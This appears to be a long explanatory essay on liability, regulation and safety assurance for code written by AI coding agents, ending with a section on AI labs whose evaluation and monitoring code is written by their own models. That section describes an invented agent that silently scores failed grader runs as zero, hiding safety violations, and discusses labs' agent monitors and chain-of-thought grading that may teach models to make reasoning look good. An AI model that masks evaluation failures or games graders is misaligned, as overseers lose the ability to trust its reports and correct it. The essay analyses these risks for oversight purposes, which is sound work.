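Seemann mentions that in June 2026 the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system on condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible. He expects people to take the chance that nothing will go wrong. The same could happen with sign-off, since a developer who has merged a hundred unread changes without trouble has little reason to read the next one.

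### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from using the excuse that Seemann's developer tries. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The defendant may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may show that someone else was partly at fault.

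Suppose the second charge empties a Californian customer's bank account, her rent payment fails, and she sues Ruth's company. The company can't defend itself by saying the agent made the assumption on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the missed rent, or that the processor's misleading field name was partly to blame.

The statute does not mention AI-written code. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author cites a different kind of case, in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The agent that wrote the retry loop fits this definition but the loop itself does not, so the customer would have to allege that the agent caused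 the harm through the code it wrote. The word "used" seems broad enough to include a company in Ruth's position, though a court could disagree.

Even if a court disagreed, the company would gain little. In a commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, lawyers say the excuse was questionable even before AB 316. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the tribunal held the airline responsible anyway. They also stress that AB 316 does not create strict liability. The customer must still prove that the AI caused her loss and that the loss was a foreseeable result of what the company did. Because the company can no longer blame the AI's autonomy, its other defences matter more, and the lawyers recommend keeping records of testing, monitoring and human oversight to support those defences.

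### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon make manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It expressly counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a consumer generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as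 they can.

The double charge falls outside the directive, which compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial loss. Suppose instead that an agent writes a loop for a motorised garage door's phone app that resends a command after a timeout. The command is "switch", which opens a closed door and closes an open one. The first command opens the door, but the app never receives the confirmation, so it resends the command and the door closes on a visitor's arm.

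The visitor has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He has never seen the code, but Article 9 of the directive helps him get evidence. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it protects trade secrets. The evidence could include the code, the test results and the transcript of the session in which the agent wrote the loop. Another commentary on Mondaq calls this right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation.

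Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer's duty covers evidence "at its disposal". If the transcript was deleted after 30 days under an ordinary retention setting, its absence alone would not seem to trigger the presumption on this wording. But the manufacturer would then have less evidence to rebut a presumption based on technical complexity.

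The court can also decide the case without knowing why the agent repeated the command. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a door that closes on someone because of a repeated command fails that test whatever the agent assumed. The transcript could show whether the developer was careful, but under strict liability that makes no difference to the visitor's claim.

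### Documentation duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers a connected garage door and its app, but generally not an ordinary website that sells subscriptions. As adopted, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years after selling the product or for as long as they support it, whichever is longer.

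| What the documentation must contain | What it would tell an engineer about the door's loop |
|---|---|
| A description of the design, the development and how the software components fit together | That the app sends commands to the door, and perhaps that it resends them |
| An assessment of cybersecurity risks | Whether anyone considered attacks that repeat a command |
| Test reports | Which security requirements the manufacturer tested |
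| A software bill of materials, meaning a list of the components in the product | Which outside libraries the app uses, but not who wrote the loop |

A manufacturer could comply with all of this without keeping any session records. The regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to identify AI-written code or record the reason for an individual line. A good risk assessment might still lead someone to question the loop.

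Many companies would struggle to produce even the list of components. ITPro's *Developers are slacking on AI-generated code safety* reports a 2026 survey by Cloudsmith, which sells tools for managing software components. In the survey, 93% of respondents said their organisation used AI-generated code, and 53% said they would need significant manual effort or time to fully report the versions and origins of their components. For severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, the regulation requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, neither of which has to include a history of who wrote the code. The article gives a different deadline, 48 hours for a detailed assessment after a breach.

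The logging duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply to Ruth's session or the one that produced the door's loop. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must record events automatically while they operate, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its intended use, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and the Act doesn't list writing ordinary software among those uses.

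If a company uses a coding agent to build a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, the EU AI Act's logging requirements cover the system's operation but not the coding session. The Act's technical documentation requirements are more relevant. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how it developed the system, including its use of outside tools, and to give the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made". Somebody at the company therefore has to write down reasons, but only for key choices, and a developer could write a plausible rationale afterwards without consulting the session.

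### When a missing record helps or harms a defendant

A court can order Ruth's company or the door's manufacturer to pay without anyone explaining why the agent wrote the code as it did. In California the customer has to prove fault, but an unchecked assumption about a payment processor may be enough, no matter who made the assumption. In the EU the visitor doesn't have to prove fault.

The missing record still affects how a case goes, sometimes in the company's favour.

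| Situation | Effect of the missing transcript on the company |
|---|---|
| The claimant must prove that the company was careless | It helps if the transcript contained a warning that the developer ignored, and harms if it contained evidence of careful checking |
| The claimant must prove only that the product was defective | It usually matters little, because the code and the accident are better evidence |
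| The company has the transcript but disobeys a court's disclosure order | It harms, because an EU court will presume a defect |
| The company deleted the transcript after it expected a lawsuit | It harms, because a court may assume that the content was damaging or impose a penalty |
| The company wants its AI vendor or another supplier to share the cost | It harms, because the company needs to show what the agent or the supplier did |

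Ruth's transcript could have helped both sides. It would have protected her by showing that the agent gave no warning. It would also have shown that the documentation was never opened, which would have helped the customer prove that the company was careless.

Liability law therefore gives companies a mixed incentive to keep session records. A company that expects its transcripts to show careful work has a legal reason to keep them. A company that suspects its developers merge code they haven't read may be safer under fault-based rules if it set a short retention period long before any complaint, even though its customers are the most likely to need an explanation.

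## What safety-critical software assurance asks for

Companies that make software for aircraft, cars and medical devices have to justify it before release, often to an outside assessor. This work, called software assurance, aims to produce justified confidence that the software does what it must and nothing dangerous. Of all fields, this one is probably the most likely to require companies to keep the reasoning behind their code.

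### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2014 guidance that manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets, submit such a case.

The main claim might be that the pump never delivers more of a painkiller in an hour than the limit for that drug. The argument breaks this into smaller claims:

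1. The limit stored in the pump is correct.
2. The software refuses any order that would exceed the limit.
3. The motor delivers the amount that the software commands.

Each of these three claims needs evidence, such as a pharmacist's signed review, test results for the limit check and measurements of the flow. An assessor can challenge the evidence or the argument. Even if all three claims are true, the patient could still get too much of the drug, for instance if a nurse loads a more concentrated solution than the pump expects.

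Product evidence comes from examining the software itself, through tests, analysis or mathematical proof. Process evidence covers how the software was made, including who wrote and reviewed each part, under which controls, and whether the version tested is the one that shipped. A session record is mostly process evidence, though the test results in it are product evidence.

Product evidence is more direct, but testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including an architect of driver-assistance software who aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance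 down to 5%:

t = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours

The testing would take about 34,000 years on one rig. Ten thousand rigs would need more than three years, and a change to the software could mean starting again. Assessors therefore also look at how the engineers worked.

### What the main standards require

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software meets their rules. Its central requirement is traceability. Engineers break each system requirement into more detailed ones and link those to the code and tests. They must be able to follow the links in both directions, so that every requirement has code and tests, and every piece of code has a requirement that explains why it is there.

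The amount of work depends on the worst effect that a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, with independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
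| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Independence means that someone other than the developer does the checking, although a tool can take that person's place.

DO-178C comes closest to requiring the author's reasoning in its rules on derived requirements, which engineers add during development and can't trace directly to a higher-level requirement. Reviewers must check that the team has correctly stated why each one exists. The design documents must also give the reasons for design decisions connected to safety requirements. If Ruth's retry loop had been aircraft software, its reliance on the order number would have needed a derived requirement, and a reviewer would have asked how anyone knew that the processor ignored repeated requests.

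A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use. If a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output, the team must qualify it by producing evidence that it is reliable enough. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools that could insert an error into level A software. A coding agent doesn't need qualification if the team fully verifies its code, but an AI reviewer does if its approval replaces a required human review.

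For cars, ISO 26262 sets four levels of strictness, based on how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Manufacturers must produce a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. They must also consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice.

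IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, defines three software safety classes based on the harm a failure could cause. *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), an article by the consultancy Innolitics, lists the activities the standard requires, including planning, requirements, architecture, verification, risk management and configuration management. Manufacturers must also be able to trace each change to a request and its approval.

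| Standard | Where it requires a reason |
|---|---|
| DO-178C | For derived requirements and for design decisions connected to safety requirements |
| DO-330 | For the team's decision on whether, and how strictly, to qualify a tool |
| ISO 26262 | In the safety case, and when a team uses methods other than the recommended ones |
| IEC 62304 | When part of the software gets a different safety class from the whole |

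These standards require traceable requirements and checks, with written reasons at certain points, but none requires a record of what the code's author was thinking. An engineer can write the reasons after the coding session, and an assessor will accept them if they are sound.

### Writing the requirements after the code

Innolitics argues that compliance depends on the evidence and provenance around code, so no code is compliant in itself, whoever writes it. It describes an imaginary team of cardiologists who use AI to write a program that detects early heart failure. Innolitics would keep most of the program and treat it as a black box. It would write down what the program should do, analyse the hazards, add code around it to reject bad inputs and implausible outputs, and test the result.

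This resembles Parnas and Clements's advice to document a system as if its designers had worked in an orderly way. It can produce a sound justification, particularly if the cardiologists write the requirements from their medical knowledge. The danger is that somebody will write them by reading the code instead. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the example that AI can work out the intended function of existing code and write requirements for it. If the code contains a mistaken assumption, the AI may turn it into a requirement, and the links between requirement, code and test will then all be in order because all three contain the same mistake.

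### Regulators' positions on AI-written code

Regulators have published more about AI built into products than about AI that writes a product's code. A neural network that helps land an aircraft has no readable logic to inspect, whereas a coding agent produces ordinary source code that existing standards already cover.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Otherwise, it said, people who rely on those outputs in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This position would apply to coding agents, although the paper doesn't name them. It is close to the rule in DO-330, and a company can satisfy it without keeping any transcripts.

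EASA's detailed proposals mostly concern AI in aviation systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that the rules EASA proposed in November 2025 cover systems that learn from data but leave generative AI for later. EASA (2026) has since consulted on guidance that also covers other techniques, such as reinforcement learning. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027.

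The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a roadmap that covers both the safety of AI and the use of AI to improve safety. The agency's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied only to its staff and contractors and expired in March 2026. *BWB and AI* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy JDA Solutions on an aircraft designed with AI, finds no FAA rule on such designs. In its reading, AI output has to meet existing safety requirements like any other design data and can't replace engineering judgement. If the FAA took the same view of software, code written by agents would have to meet DO-178C in full.

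The FAA and NASA are also considering three "overarching properties" as a different basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit: intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, intent means that the written requirements capture what people need, correctness means that the product meets those requirements, and innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) builds assurance arguments on these properties for an imaginary system that uses neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

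The FDA's recent publications also concern AI inside the product. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it might regulate medical devices that contain generative AI. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions and is not guidance, as FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* stresses. The agency might finalize its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in late 2026, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Innolitics claims that the FDA never sees a device's code, only the documentation, risk file and test evidence. If so, the agency relies heavily on the manufacturer to ensure that those documents match the code.

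Standards bodies have gone furthest towards covering AI as an author of code. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI that helps to design or develop safety-related functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope of the report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, includes the same use and adds verification. The draft of TS 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). An aviation standard on AI, ED-324, is due at the end of 2026.

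Companies have to fit AI into rules written for predictable tools. ELISA's introductory slides note that AI gives approximate results that can vary, and raise the question of whether anyone can explain how it reached a decision. The slides conclude that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes, but EASA warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough on its own.

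### An agent changes a dose limit

The following example is invented. An infusion pump refuses any continuous rate above a drug's hourly limit, which is 10 milligrams for one painkiller. The manufacturer adds a bolus, an extra dose that a nurse can give by pressing a button. The requirement reads, "The pump shall refuse any dose above the drug's hourly limit." Lena, a developer, asks a coding agent to extend the limit check to boluses.

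The agent notices that the requirement is ambiguous. The limit could apply to everything the patient receives in an hour, or to the continuous rate and the bolus separately. It chooses to check them separately, because the existing function takes one amount at a time. It mentions this choice halfway through a long message, and Lena accepts the change. A patient on 8 milligrams an hour then gets a bolus of 6. Each amount is below the 10-milligram limit, so the pump accepts both, and the patient receives 14 milligrams in an hour.

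An assessor who examined the change before release might ask the following questions.

| Question | Code | Tests | Requirements | Session record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which doses will the pump accept? | Yes | Only for the values tried | No, only which it should accept | Only as the agent described it |
| Which hazard should the check prevent? | No | No | Yes, through the link to the risk analysis | Only if somebody mentioned it |
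| Should the limit apply to the total? | No | No | No, the wording is ambiguous | No, but it shows that the agent saw the ambiguity |
| Why does the code check each dose separately? | No | No | No | Yes, as far as the agent's message is accurate |
| Who or what wrote the tests, and from which information? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is 10 milligrams a safe limit? | No | No | They give the number but not the medical evidence | No |

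The assessor can answer the fourth and fifth questions only from the session record. A pharmacist has to decide whether the limit should cover the total, but the assessor would see from the record that somebody should ask one.

The requirements could have shown this too. If Lena had added a derived requirement that the pump check the two amounts separately, and recorded the agent's reason with it, a reviewer would probably have noticed that programming convenience is a poor reason for a medical decision. The session matters here because it contains a decision that belonged in the requirements.

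### When one model writes the code, the tests and the review

If Lena's company uses the same model to write the tests and review the change, the model may repeat its earlier interpretation of the requirement. It would then write tests that pass when the pump accepts 8 and 6 milligrams, and approve the code when they pass. The company would have three pieces of evidence that all depend on one interpretation.

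A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement in one change out of 100, and a tester and a reviewer each catch nine in ten of these mistakes. If their failures are independent, one change in 10,000 gets past both. If they share the agent's misreading half the time, and then catch nothing, the rate is

0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.005

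That is about one change in 200, or 50 times as many.

People make shared mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

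AI models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study didn't measure code review, so the 60% can't go into the calculation above. But it suggests that adding a second vendor's model provides less independence than adding a second person normally would. The FeatureArc coding benchmark provides similar evidence, because agents' own passing tests were a poor guide to whether their code was right.

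Some development methods give even more of the steps to AI. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes models that write requirements for aircraft software. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) use models to write code for adaptive cruise control and improve it with feedback from tests and simulation. This feedback removes many errors, but not those that the tests or simulation share with the code. AI can also write the assurance case. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, reports that NASA researchers cautioned against this, but Parasoft considers it useful if the model can draw only on verifiable sources.

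Although DO-178C lets a tool provide independence, a company has a weak case for calling three separate sessions independent checkers if all three use the same model and the same ambiguous sentence. A tester who hasn't seen the code and who learns the clinical purpose of the limit from a pharmacist would be much more independent. The session record helps an assessor find out which kind of checking the company had.

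### The case that the author's reasoning doesn't matter

A serious objection to looking for the author's reasoning at all is that the reasoning has no effect on the patient. A program's behaviour depends on its text, the compiler and the machine that runs it. A programmer can write a correct limit check by luck or a wrong one for excellent reasons, so anyone who wants to know whether a check is safe should examine the check itself.

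A formal proof can cover all inputs, while testing examines only some. A proof checker is a fairly small program that verifies each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. An AI model can try many proofs, and the checker will reject the invalid ones. Reasoning traces and agents' reports offer no such guarantee, since they are often incomplete or wrong. On this view, companies should spend money on verification instead of archiving sessions.

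Experience with verified software supports the objection. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that most of it translates programs correctly. The errors they found in CompCert were all in parts the proof didn't cover.

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but AI is changing that. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs, specifications and proofs for HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks. After two repairs, all 164 packages passed a final audit by AI. The agents needed much human guidance, and the researchers had developed their method on the same tasks. In a separate test, agents had to write specifications for 31 existing programs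 and get them through a proof checker. When the programming language had its ordinary rules, they succeeded on all 31 within four attempts.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applies the idea to safety-critical software. Vibe coding means accepting AI's code with little review, and Wei and Zhu think it offers no route to certification under DO-178C or ISO 26262. Their system uses established engineering tools to build formal models and check AI-written Java against them, without requiring the developer to read the models. They call the resulting evidence a step towards certification.

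### What a proof leaves out

Zhai and colleagues define the kind of proof they use as follows. Let φ be a condition on the program's starting state and ψ a condition that relates the start to the end. The proof establishes that

if φ holds at the start and the program finishes, then ψ holds at the end.

Somebody has to choose φ and ψ. For the pump, let r be the milligrams delivered in an hour at the continuous rate, and b the milligrams in the bolus. If Lena's agent wrote the specification, φ might be that neither is negative, and ψ that the pump accepts an order only when r ≤ 10 and b ≤ 10. The code meets this specification for every possible input, so the proof succeeds, but the pump can still accept an order for 20 milligrams in an hour. To protect the patient, the specification would have to require r + b ≤ 10, or a stricter limit that adds up every bolus in the past hour.

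In terms of the overarching properties, the code is correct but fails on intent. The strictest testing in DO-178C's table would not help either. The check has two conditions, so three tests can show that each affects the outcome on its own:

| Continuous dose in an hour | Bolus | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mg | 6 mg | Accept |
| 12 mg | 6 mg | Refuse |
| 8 mg | 12 mg | Refuse |

All three pass, and the first is the overdose itself.

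Agents make such mistakes in practice. In work by Zhai and colleagues, an agent had to specify a loop that adds the numbers from N down to 1. Two of three attempts produced a valid proof that covered only N ≤ 0, where the loop does nothing. A separate check for missing inputs caught both. Another specification, for a function that splits text at spaces, covered only four of the 29 characters that Python treats as white space.

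The rules that describe the programming language can also be wrong. An early version of the rules Zhai and colleagues used gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, where Python gives −2. A proof that relies on such a rule can be valid and still be wrong about what the program does when it runs. Zhai and colleagues' definition of correctness also accepts a program that never finishes, because the condition on the end state never applies, and this limit matters for a pump.

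One study tested whether a successful proof is enough to show that a package is sound. It used 12 pairs of packages, each with one sound and one defective version, and all 24 passed the proof checker. In one defective package, an extra rule skipped the faulty code and supplied the right answer. An AI audit identified all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages.

That result partly supports the objection, because the auditors examined the programs, specifications and assumptions, which they could do without knowing the author's reasoning. But the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 100% for each figure, and the researchers had planted the defects. An auditor can spot a specification that omits positive numbers if the task plainly includes them. In the pump's case, the task was ambiguous, so an auditor reading the same sentence could accept the agent's interpretation.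 With the message in which the agent explained its choice, the auditor would have known where to look.

### Where the objection succeeds

The objection succeeds when people can state exactly what the software must do, without relying on what its author assumed. A file compression program, for example, must return every file unchanged after compression and decompression, a requirement that fits on one line. If a checker has verified this for all files, an engineer has little reason to care why the author chose one method over another, except perhaps to make the program faster. Sorting routines, many cryptographic functions and large parts of a compiler are similar.

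It also works fairly well when a specification depends on conditions everyone can see. Zhai and colleagues proved that a system for blockchain transactions refuses six operations while it is paused, for inputs within stated bounds. The proof assumes unlimited computation, which real transactions don't have. Because the assumption is written down, a reviewer can decide whether it matters.

The objection is weaker for software that controls physical machines. A proof about cruise control depends on a model of the brakes, the road and the sensors, and engineers have to test that model against real cars. The reasons for the model's assumptions may be in the requirements, in old test reports or only in an AI coding session.

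Formal proof fails when the uncertain part is what people want or how another system behaves. The pump's limit and Ruth's loop are both examples. An agent could have proved that the loop always sends the same order number, and customers would still have paid twice, because the processor ignored the number. Most business software depends on many such assumptions, and few companies write formal specifications for it.

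Even then, a company doesn't necessarily need the whole transcript. If Lena had copied the agent's choice into the requirements and asked a pharmacist about it before release, losing the session would have mattered much less. But she would have had to notice the choice first, and if she didn't, a reviewer could find it later only if the company had kept the session.

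## When AI developers' own code is written by their models

The companies that sell coding agents also use them on their own code. At Anthropic and OpenAI, that code includes programs that train the next model, test it for dangerous behaviour and monitor it once people start using it. A mistake in a program that tests models can do more harm than the one in Ruth's retry loop, which charged a customer twice. It can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, and that model may then write the tests for its successor.

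### An error that makes a model look safer

In this invented example, a laboratory wants to know how often a new model opens files that its instructions put off limits, so it gives the model 1,000 tasks. A second model, the grader, reads the transcript of each run and returns 1 if it finds a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The laboratory will release the new model only if the violation rate is below 2%.

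When a transcript is too long, the grader returns an error and the scoring program crashes. Tomas, a researcher, asks a coding agent to stop the crashes. The agent considers splitting the long transcripts, leaving their results blank or recording a 0. The results page needs a number for every run, so the agent records a 0. The tests pass, and the commit message is "Handle grader errors".

| Transcripts | Runs | Actual violations | Violations the program counts |
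|---|---|---|---|
| Short enough for the grader | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Too long for the grader | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 39 (3.9%) | 9 (0.9%) |

The laboratory sees a violation rate of 0.9% and releases a model whose true rate is nearly twice the limit. The violations cluster in the long runs because a model that works for longer has more chances to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the same point about the company's own long-running models. The laboratory would still have released the model if it had left the results blank, which looks more careful, because it would then have counted 9 violations in 900 runs, or 1.0%.

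Eight months later, the model opens a customer's confidential files during a long task. An investigator traces the decision to release the model back to the 0.9% figure and has several questions.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which test results did the faulty code produce? | The version of the scoring program behind each result |
| What was the true rate? | The transcripts of the 1,000 runs, so that a repaired program can score them again |
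| Why did the agent record a 0, and did Tomas know? | The coding session |
| Which later models did this one help to build? | A list of the code and training data it produced |

To correct the number, the investigator needs the transcripts of the test runs. The coding session doesn't help with that, but it is more useful for finding out whether the agent meant to hide the violations. One session seldom settles this, though, because an agent with bad intentions could give the same sensible reason about the results page.

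A pattern across many sessions is better evidence. Suppose the investigator finds 20 errors in evaluation code that agents wrote, and 15 of them make models look safer. If innocent errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 15 or more would be about 2%. But even innocent errors that survive probably lean that way, because people look for the cause of an alarming result and fix it, and they have less reason to question a reassuring one. A fair count has to include the errors that people fixed before the merge, and often only the sessions contain those.

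OpenAI has reported a related mistake, in which graders accidentally scored models' chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make it harder for people to tell what the model is doing. OpenAI found no clear sign of this in the affected models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

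### How much of the work the models do

Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but people could still be making all the research decisions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure more than code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

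Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal documents, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Claude was therefore rating how much work Claude had done, using whatever people and agents had written down. The index is too low if employees discuss their own work more than their agents' work, and it may be too high if agents write long reports on small jobs. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a more modest estimate from the company's August risk report, in which AI makes research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

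In the same month as Anthropic's index, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by its own measurements. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

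The post also contains good evidence that people are still heavily involved. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a model. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates are approximate.

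The interventions are a reason to keep the sessions, because when a researcher stops an agent and redirects it, the transcript may be the only record of that human decision about the code. The post also mentions that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, one team stopped holding them, and researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main support channels. OpenAI thinks this shows a bottleneck easing, and it surely saves time. But a question to an agent stays in one researcher's session, while colleagues can later search a shared channel, and the person who answers there stays familiar with the system.

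The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers there presumably have less time than before to notice small errors, such as a 0 in the wrong place.

### What the companies say about their agents' transcripts

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about how they monitor their agents than about how long they keep the transcripts. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to at least 21,000. Mint adds that a second system examines work afterward, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts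 a week for further automated review, and escalates about 50 of those to people.

OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents before the summer of 2026, mainly in the deployments and training runs it considered riskiest. It has since extended the monitoring to more work involving tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything concerning to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November the company was monitoring all internal deployments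 that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

This kind of monitoring would probably not have caught the error in Tomas's scoring program. OpenAI's automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. Tomas's agent did what he asked, in files it was allowed to edit.

On record-keeping, OpenAI has gone further, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". A Chinese-language summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists the main guidelines:

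- The company should store agents' interaction records from training, evaluation and internal deployment in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can use them later.
- A team member who did not write the safety case should write a dissent report looking for holes in it, and the training team must respond.
- Senior leaders should review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Auditors should have enough access to verify the case.
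- During the investigation of a serious incident, employees should be able to request the raw transcripts.

The rule on records would cover both the 1,000 test runs and the session in which the agent edited the scoring program. 杨's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the training process should make it easy to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, which would answer the last question in the investigator's table. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability.

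OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice in September, and in November it announced that it had introduced safety cases. But the summaries of the guidelines mention neither a retention period nor a link from a commit to the session that produced it. Anthropic stores enterprise customers' Claude Code transcripts for six years by default, but it seems not to have published a retention period for its own agents' transcripts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases". It may therefore not cover an agent used only within the company, even if that agent wrote the tests for a model that the framework does cover.

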